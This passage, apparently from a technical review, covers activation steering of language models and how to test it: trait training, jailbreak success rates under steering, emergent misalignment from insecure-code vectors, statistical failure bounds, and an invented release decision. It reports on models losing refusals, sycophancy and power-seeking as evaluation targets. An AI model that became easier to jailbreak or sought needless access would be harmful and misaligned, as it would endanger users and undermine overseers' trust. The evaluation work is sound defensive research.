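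For trait d, the program compares the good answer y⁺ with the flawed answer y_d⁻:

m_d = β[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y_d⁻)/π₀(y_d⁻))]

L_d = −ln(1/(1 + e^(−m_d)))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant. The loss L_d falls as the model in training favours the good answer more than the original did. The two models are identical at the start, so m_d is 0 and every loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers set a loss limit of 0.5 for each trait. A comparison meets this limit when the model's implied preference for the good answer reaches about 61%.

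The program minimises

Σ(1 + λ_d)L_d − Σλ_d ε_d

where ε_d is the limit and λ_d is a multiplier that rises while its trait exceeds the limit, much as in constrained ablation. But each loss here is also part of the objective, so its weight never falls below 1. The paper's formula lets a multiplier fall again once its trait meets the limit, whereas its pseudocode only ever raises multipliers.

These are the scores for the original model, for preference training with equal weights, and for training with the limits:

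| Model and training | Resists sycophancy | Trustworthy | Empathetic | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | −2.8 | −2.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, equal weights | −4.8 | −6.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, with limits | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 1.9 | −2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, equal weights | 15.2 | −3.4 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, with limits | 14.5 | 13.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

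Equal weights improved some traits but worsened others, while the limits gave positive scores on all four. On Qwen, two existing methods also gave positive scores on all four traits, but their scores were lower than those from the limits on most traits.

It's hard to see how the multipliers could have produced such large differences. With 1,331 training examples, batches of 16 and three passes through the data, training takes about 250 steps. At the reported step size of 0.01, the multiplier for a trait whose loss never improved would grow by about 0.002 per step and end near 0.5, which would raise the trait's weight from 1 to 1.5. A loss that got worse would raise the weight further, but this still seems a mild correction to move trustworthiness on Qwen from −3.4 to 13.1. The paper's error margins do not cover differences between training runs, so repeating the training would be useful.

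The scores are also less impressive than they look. They are on a logarithmic scale, adjusted for the strictness of the judges and the difficulty of the questions. A score of 14.5 corresponds to about one failure in two million on a typical item, which a few hundred test questions can't establish. On a separate benchmark in which users suggest wrong answers, the same model still adopted the user's answer 54% of the time, down from 87% for the original model.

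Refusal improved even though none of the four limits concerns it. On XSTest, the trained Qwen model refused 64.3% of unsafe prompts, up from 38.0%, and answered 98% of harmless ones, up from 95%. This is encouraging evidence that a model can become more agreeable without becoming less safe. But the model still failed to refuse more than a third of the unsafe prompts, and the test included no attacks. A developer who needs reliable refusals could add refusal as a fifth trait with its own limit, but would still have to measure how often attacks succeed.

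### Training a model to tolerate steering

A developer who wants to keep the flexibility of a vector can instead train the model to be less disturbed by it. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, did this with vectors meant to make Llama-2-7B more cautious. Strong steering also made its ordinary answers worse. Their method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes the model as follows:

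1. Make a random steering vector from sentences about a concept such as crime or anger, and choose a random strength, positive or negative.
2. Run the model with this vector on ordinary harmless prompts.
3. Adjust the weights so that its next-token probabilities come closer to those of the original, unsteered model.
4. On some batches, leave out the vector, so that the model also keeps working normally without steering.

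This could have taught the model to ignore steering altogether. It didn't, apparently because attacks look so different from the training prompts that steering still affected the answers to them. These are some of the results, with answer quality graded from 1 to 10 by a benchmark called MT-Bench:

| Model | Strength of steering towards caution | Attack success | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
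| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 5.17 |
| Preference training for safety | 0 | 14.3% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer and preference training | 0.125 | 13.5% | 6.30 |

The training clearly reduced the damage to ordinary answers. The abstract's claim that the best method prevents 44% of attacks overstates the safety gain, since a fall from 20.3% to 13.5% is a reduction of about a third. Preference training without any steering produced most of that reduction. Steering the original model only when a separate classifier flagged a request did about as well as KL-then-steer alone.

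One round of training had the advantage of working with more than one vector. When the researchers steered the same trained model with a vector against sycophancy, it adopted users' wrong suggestions less often and gave more correct answers than the original model steered at the same strength.

KL-then-steer would need changes to work with a personality vector, because it trains the steered model to behave normally on ordinary prompts, where a personality should show. A developer would have to apply the KL penalty to harmful prompts instead and reward the trait on harmless ones.

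The transcoder from Yu and colleagues follows this plan. It also protected against vectors they made afterwards by optimising for the trait alone. With such a vector, attack success on Gemma-3-4B was 42.5% in the original model and 14.4% with the transcoder, at almost the same trait score. But the temporary vector used in training and all the later ones were for corrigibility, so it is unclear whether a transcoder trained for one trait would protect against a vector for another.

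### Cost, reversibility and control of strength

Training takes more work at the start than steering. Making a vector takes only a few hundred answers, whereas each of Maiya and colleagues' characters needed two rounds of fine-tuning and thousands of generated texts. At run time, steering takes one addition per entry of the residual stream at each steered layer, but a trained character adds no work if the developer merges the adapter into the weights.

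The larger difference is that an operator who steers during inference can adjust the strength without retraining, and can even give two users in the same batch different vectors or strengths. Preventative steering applies its coefficient only during training, so each new value needs a new training run. Tang and colleagues needed 78 runs to compare 13 coefficients for two traits on three models. Prompts need no training, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that they don't offer continuous control of strength.

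Fine control over a trait is less valuable if strengthening the trait always brings more side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that stronger steering generally increases both. On the two models it covers, any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also caused more side effects overall.

Steering is also easier to undo than training, because setting the coefficient to zero restores the unsteered model exactly. A developer can undo training by removing a separate adapter or going back to a saved copy of the old weights, but further training does not reliably remove a change. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes experiments on five models with steering built permanently into the weights. Later fine-tuning sometimes brought back the old behaviour, but even then the edit to the weights remained.

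A trained character has one fixed strength, so a developer can test the safety of the exact model that users will get, whereas the developer would have to test a steered model at every coefficient an operator might choose. But the results apply only to the weights that were tested. If the developer later fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose, both its character and its refusals may change, so the developer has to repeat the tests.

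## Testing a steered model and judging what the tests show

Testing a steered model by counting its unsafe answers to a list of harmful requests can miss most of the damage steering does. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models in ways that barely changed their answers to plain harmful requests but made all four easier to attack.

### What a test on plain requests misses

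Goyal and Daumé ask how specific steering is, meaning how far it changes the intended behaviour and nothing else. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, stay the same.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. A model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
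- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives unusual inputs, such as attacks.

Their main experiment steered models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They compared five steering methods, each with a safeguard meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests. For the attacks, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 published jailbreak prompts. The table gives the unsteered model's share of safe answers and the range of changes across the five methods, in percentage points:

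| Model | Plain requests: unsteered | Change | Under attack: unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

The good results on plain requests are partly due to how Goyal and Daumé tuned the methods. For each method with a coefficient, they chose the value that best combined answering harmless requests with refusing plain harmful ones. They did not select for resistance to attacks.

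The safeguards helped little under attack. For four of the methods, the safeguard was a set of harmful requests paired with refusals. Under attack, Llama-3.1-8B lost 27 to 32 points without these pairs and 19 to 30 points with them.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that attack wording moves a harmful request's activations close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer one kind of request also makes it more willing to answer the other. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the activations, which is suggestive but can hide differences in other dimensions.

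Steering models to rely on a supplied document over their own memory produced the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B remained about as accurate without a document, but with an irrelevant document its accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%.

None of these vectors was for a personality trait, but trait vectors can behave the same way. When Li and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B with their self-awareness vector and added a simple attack, the attack success rate reached 80%, almost twice the steered model's rate on plain requests.

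### A test procedure

A developer can catch most of these problems by testing in this order:

1. Measure the unsteered model first, using the same requests, system prompt, sampling settings and judge as for the steered model. An attack success rate of 10% would be a serious loss for one model and an improvement for another.

2. Sweep the coefficient in both signs, to slightly beyond the strongest setting an operator could use. Harm does not always rise steadily. In one experiment by Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, the share of coherent harmful answers from Qwen3.5-27B was 0.3% at a coefficient of 1, 37.4% at 2.5 and zero at 5. A developer who tested only 1 and 5 would have missed the danger.

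3. Match trait strength before comparing methods. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports that raising the coefficient from 0 to 2.5 increased one model's impoliteness score by about 41 points on average, while a vector for respectfulness slightly lowered its own trait score. A method may look safer only because it produced less of the trait. The comparison should include a prompt that asks for the same trait, since some profiles are safe when prompted and unsafe when steered.

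4. Use several safety benchmarks and report each one separately, because they can disagree about whether steering made a model safer.

5. Count false refusals. A rise shows that the model has become less useful, but a fall can also be a warning. As Li and colleagues increased the coefficient of the self-awareness vector, false refusals on the Qwen models fell while attacks succeeded more often.

6. Separate refusals, harmful compliance and incoherent answers, with a fourth group for harmless replies that aren't refusals. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent at a coefficient of 5, so the zero did not mean that the model was safe. It also matters which answers the developer divides by. If 20 of 100 answers are harmful and 60 are gibberish, the harmful share is 20% of all answers but 50% of the coherent ones.

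7. Hold out whole types of attack. If a developer splits the prompts from one attack at random, near-copies end up in both development and testing. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning a vector on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones. At least one attack should adapt to the steered model, since this is what got past BarrierSteer on Gemma-2-9B.

8. Retest after any change of model, layer or vector. Cao and colleagues found that steering only two of four layers cut coherent harmful answers from 33.6% to 0.3%. Siu and colleagues made two vectors for Llama-3.1-8B with the same purpose, to stop it inventing facts, but by different methods. One also reduced answers that contradict a supplied text, while the other increased them.

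The developer should use one set of requests to choose a vector and coefficient, and a fresh set for the final test.

Siu and colleagues also discard any setting that changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount. This check takes little compute and could shorten the search. Without it, side effects often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. The limit would need to be looser for personality steering, which is supposed to change ordinary answers.

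### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a steered model gives no unsafe answers to 300 independent harmful requests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The probability of seeing no failures falls to 5% when the failure rate p is 0.99%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the fact that there were no failures, gives a weaker bound of 7%.

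A failure rate of 1% still allows 10,000 unsafe answers in a million harmful requests. For small rates the bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of requests, so each tenfold improvement takes ten times as many:

| Requests with no failure | 95% bound on failure rate | Failures allowed per million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The test prompts must also be independent. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 attack prompts come from only 100 harmful requests, and a model that answers a request unsafely under one attack is probably more likely to answer the same request unsafely under another. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.2, the 2,500 prompts provide about as much information as 430 independent ones.

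A claim about new attacks depends more on the number of different attacks tested than on the number of prompts. Even if all 25 jailbreak prompts had failed every time, up to 11% of similar prompts might still work (the 95% upper bound). This bound doesn't apply to attackers, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

Ordinary users can also invalidate a bound on the failure rate if their mix of requests differs from the test set's. Suppose a model fails on 8% of harmful medical requests and 0.2% of other harmful requests. If 10% of the harmful requests in the test set are medical, the overall failure rate is just under 1%. In a clinic where 80% are medical, it is 6.4%.

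#### Comparing two models on the same requests

To find out how much harm steering adds, the developer should give both models the same requests and look at where their results differ. If b requests fail only with steering and c fail only without it, out of n, then the increase and its standard error are

increase = (b − c)/n

standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 requests fail without steering and 70 fail with it. Of these, 30 fail only with steering (b) and 10 fail only without it (c). The failure rate rises by 2 points, give or take 1.2 points at 95% confidence. If the two models had answered different requests, the margin would have been 2.1 points, and the increase could have been due to chance.

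### Estimating rarer failures

So far each request has counted as a success or a failure, but a chat model usually picks its words at random, so it may refuse a request a thousand times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by sending 313 harmful requests, without any attack, to five unsteered chat models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

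Some of this rise may come from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that never produce a harmful answer will still be flagged at least once in 10,000 tries.

Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an established way of estimating rare events:

1. Steer a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. This is the sampling model.
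2. Draw k answers x from the sampling model and have a judge set h(x) to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.
3. Weight each answer by how much more or less likely it is under the model being tested, and average:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] h(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the tested model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the sampling model does. Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the sampling model once in five. Of 500 answers from the sampling model, about 100 will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.0001. Of 500 answers from the tested model, probably none would be harmful.

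If the sampling model differs too much from the tested one, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the two models close, for example by switching to the tested model after the first few tokens. In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

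Angell and colleagues also estimated how often unsteered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are sycophantic or make up facts. They used trait vectors only to build the sampling models. The formula would also work for a steered model, since it requires only each answer's probability under the tested model and under the sampling model. A developer could test the model with its trait vector applied and use a copy steered further towards harm as the sampling model, although Angell and colleagues did not try this.

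The main weakness is that the estimate can be too low with no sign that it is. If the sampling model almost never produces a kind of harmful answer that the tested model does, the sample will probably contain no answers of that kind. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, but left out requests for which none of those answers was harmful. Estimates far below 1 in 10,000 are therefore largely unchecked.

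#### From one request to many

An accurate risk estimate for one request is also a poor guide to the risk of the same request in other words. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated risk on Phi-4 was about one in a million as written and 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings, which were ordinary paraphrases rather than attacks.

With estimates for many requests, a developer can predict how bad the worst of n new ones will be. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one new request exceeds τ is

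1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99% of requests have a risk of at most 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 has a higher risk. Angell and colleagues made such predictions from 30% of their 7,725 rewordings, and the predictions roughly matched the results for the other 70%. They split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question probably ended up in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new questions. Such predictions also assume that future requests resemble the tested ones.

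### Combining traits

Two steering vectors that each pass every test alone can fail when applied together. Suppose that on some harmful request, an unsteered model's activation is 10 units above the level at which the model stops refusing. A warmth vector and a brevity vector each lower it by 6 units, so the model refuses with either one. With both, the activation is 2 units below that level, and the model complies. Cutting both coefficients by a fifth would reduce the total drop to 9.6 units, which is barely small enough for the model to refuse. In a real model, later layers can make the combined effect larger or smaller than the sum, so the developer has to test the two vectors together.

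Traits also interfere with each other. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered two 8-billion-parameter models towards and away from each Big Five trait. A judge scored all five traits from 1 to 5 each time. These are the differences between steering towards a trait and away from it on Llama-3-8B, first with the original vectors and then with vectors adjusted to be at right angles to one another:

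| Steered trait | Its own change, original | Largest other change, original | Its own change, adjusted | Largest other change, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism, −3.5 | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −2.9 | 2.9 | Agreeableness, +2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −3.1 | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness, +2.8 | 3.7 | Neuroticism, −3.1 |
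| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 | 3.2 | Agreeableness, −3.1 |

With the original vectors, steering towards openness changed neuroticism more than openness. Putting the vectors at right angles to each other hardly helped, just as removing the refusal direction from a trait vector does little to restore refusals. This change also seemed to make the answers less fluent. The fluency score for high openness was about 4.4, compared with 5.0 in the group's earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), though other differences between the two papers may have contributed.

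The judge may cause some of the interference by rating a pleasant, well-organised answer as open, conscientious and calm, whatever the vector changed. Feng and colleagues found much weaker interference between nervousness and carelessness. Their vectors for the two traits were strongly correlated (+0.60), but steering with the nervousness vector changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness.

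*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a way to reduce interference between traits by making each steering vector while the earlier ones are already applied to the model. It leaves the steering of safety alignment to future work, and reducing this interference wouldn't necessarily reduce the harm steering does to the model's ability to refuse unsafe requests.

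Five traits make 10 pairs, or 40 combinations if each trait can be steered high or low, even before varying the steering strength. Testing traits one at a time is a poor substitute for testing these pairs. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports that the outcome of steering a pair depends on whether each trait is already shown by default or easily brought out by steering. A developer can limit the testing needed by approving a few complete profiles instead of letting operators mix traits freely.

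### Harm beyond refusal

A steering vector can make a model unsafe on subjects unrelated to the examples it was derived from. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow sets of unsafe examples, such as insecure code, and derived vectors from the resulting changes in activations. They added these vectors to the original models. With the insecure-code vector, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers to 23.3% of requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and 35.3% from the HEx-PHI benchmark, up from zero on both. The requests covered subjects such as disinformation and fraud. Five other models also became less safe.

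A vector derived in the same way from secure code produced no harmful answers that met the researchers' criteria on either benchmark, so steering does not by itself cause the damage. Yet the fine-tuned model that this vector came from gave coherent harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests on one benchmark and 15.0% on the other. Testing either a fine-tuned model or a vector made from it therefore doesn't establish that the other is safe.

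The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives both 23.3% and 33.6% for what appears to be the same setting on StrongREJECT. A developer should run important tests more than once.

Cao and colleagues call this broad misalignment, but they measured it with harmful requests. Their results show that refusal can fail across many subjects, which an ordinary refusal benchmark would detect. They don't show whether the steered models became dishonest or power-seeking. The fine-tuned GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues studied had the opposite profile, since it typically refused harmful requests but gave alarming answers to innocent questions. To find that kind of change in a steered model, a developer needs other tests:

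- For honesty, ask the model to rephrase someone's opinion and check whether it has changed the meaning. Siu and colleagues use a test of this kind, along with TruthfulQA. A wrong answer to a factual question may be a mistake, so it also helps to give the model a reason to mislead, such as a sales role and a product with a known fault.
- For sycophancy, ask the same question on behalf of users with opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changes to suit the user.
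- For power-seeking, ask open-ended questions about what the model would do with more influence, then give it tasks in which it could take more access or money than it needs. The tasks matter because a model's actions may not match its words.

Siu and colleagues' 18 datasets cover sycophancy and several kinds of honesty, but none measures power-seeking. General ability was again a poor guide to safety in their results. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average, while social behaviour and moral and political judgment changed much more. Steering to reduce hallucination shifted one model's political answers to the right by up to 25 points and another's to the left by up to 28.

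### A worked release decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company wants its support chatbot to be warmer, with a warmth score of at least 70 out of 100. It has a warmth vector and a version repaired by constrained ablation. These are the development results:

| Setting | Warmth | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, familiar attacks | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
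| Unsteered | 41 | 2% | 9% | 4% |
| Original vector, coefficient 1 | 74 | 7% | 34% | 3% |
| Repaired vector, coefficient 1 | 73 | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Repaired vector, coefficient 1.5 | 82 | 3% | 16% | 9% |

Negative coefficients made the model colder but no safer. At a coefficient of 1, the two vectors produced almost the same warmth, so comparing them is fair, and the repaired vector was clearly better.

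The company sets a limit for each measure before the final test and allows itself two attempts. A model passes if, on every measure, the upper end of a 95% interval for the increase is below the limit. The chance of accepting a model that exceeds a limit is then about 2.5% per attempt, or 5% over both. Because the model must pass on every measure, the company doesn't need a further correction for the number of measures.

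The first attempt uses 1,000 new requests with a type of attack that was not used in development. Steering raises the number of unsafe answers from 100 to 128: 45 requests get an unsafe answer only with steering, and 17 only without it. The increase of 2.8 points is below the 3-point limit, but the model fails because the upper end of the confidence interval is 4.3 points. If the true increase is 2.8 points, showing that it is below 3 would take roughly 60,000 requests.

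The company lowers the coefficient to 0.8 instead, which still gives a warmth score of 70. It repeats every test with new requests and another attack type that it had kept in reserve:

| Failures per 1,000 tests | Unsteered | Steered | Only steered fails / only unsteered fails | Upper end of increase (points) | Limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, plain requests | 21 | 20 | 6 / 7 | 0.6 | 1 |
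| Unsafe answers, new attack type | 98 | 103 | 19 / 14 | 1.6 | 3 |
| False refusals | 40 | 44 | 12 / 8 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Sycophantic answers | 120 | 136 | 36 / 20 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Opinions altered in rephrasing | 50 | 53 | 15 / 12 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Needless access taken in tasks | 30 | 31 | 7 / 6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The steered model passes. Only five of its answers under attack are incoherent, so gibberish isn't hiding a loss of safety.

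These limits cover only the unsafe answers that steering adds. If the chatbot receives 5,000 plain harmful requests a month, it will give about 100 unsafe answers with or without the vector. The company also tests 300 requests in the most dangerous categories and finds no failures. It expects 200 such requests a month, so a 1% upper bound on the failure rate still allows two unsafe answers a month. The company decides that this is too many and keeps a separate filter on the chatbot's output.

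The company releases the repaired vector at a fixed coefficient of 0.8, with the filter on. A month later, the support team asks for a second vector to make the answers shorter. The second vector has passed the same tests on its own, but the company has never tested the two together, so it repeats the whole procedure with both vectors before adding the new one.
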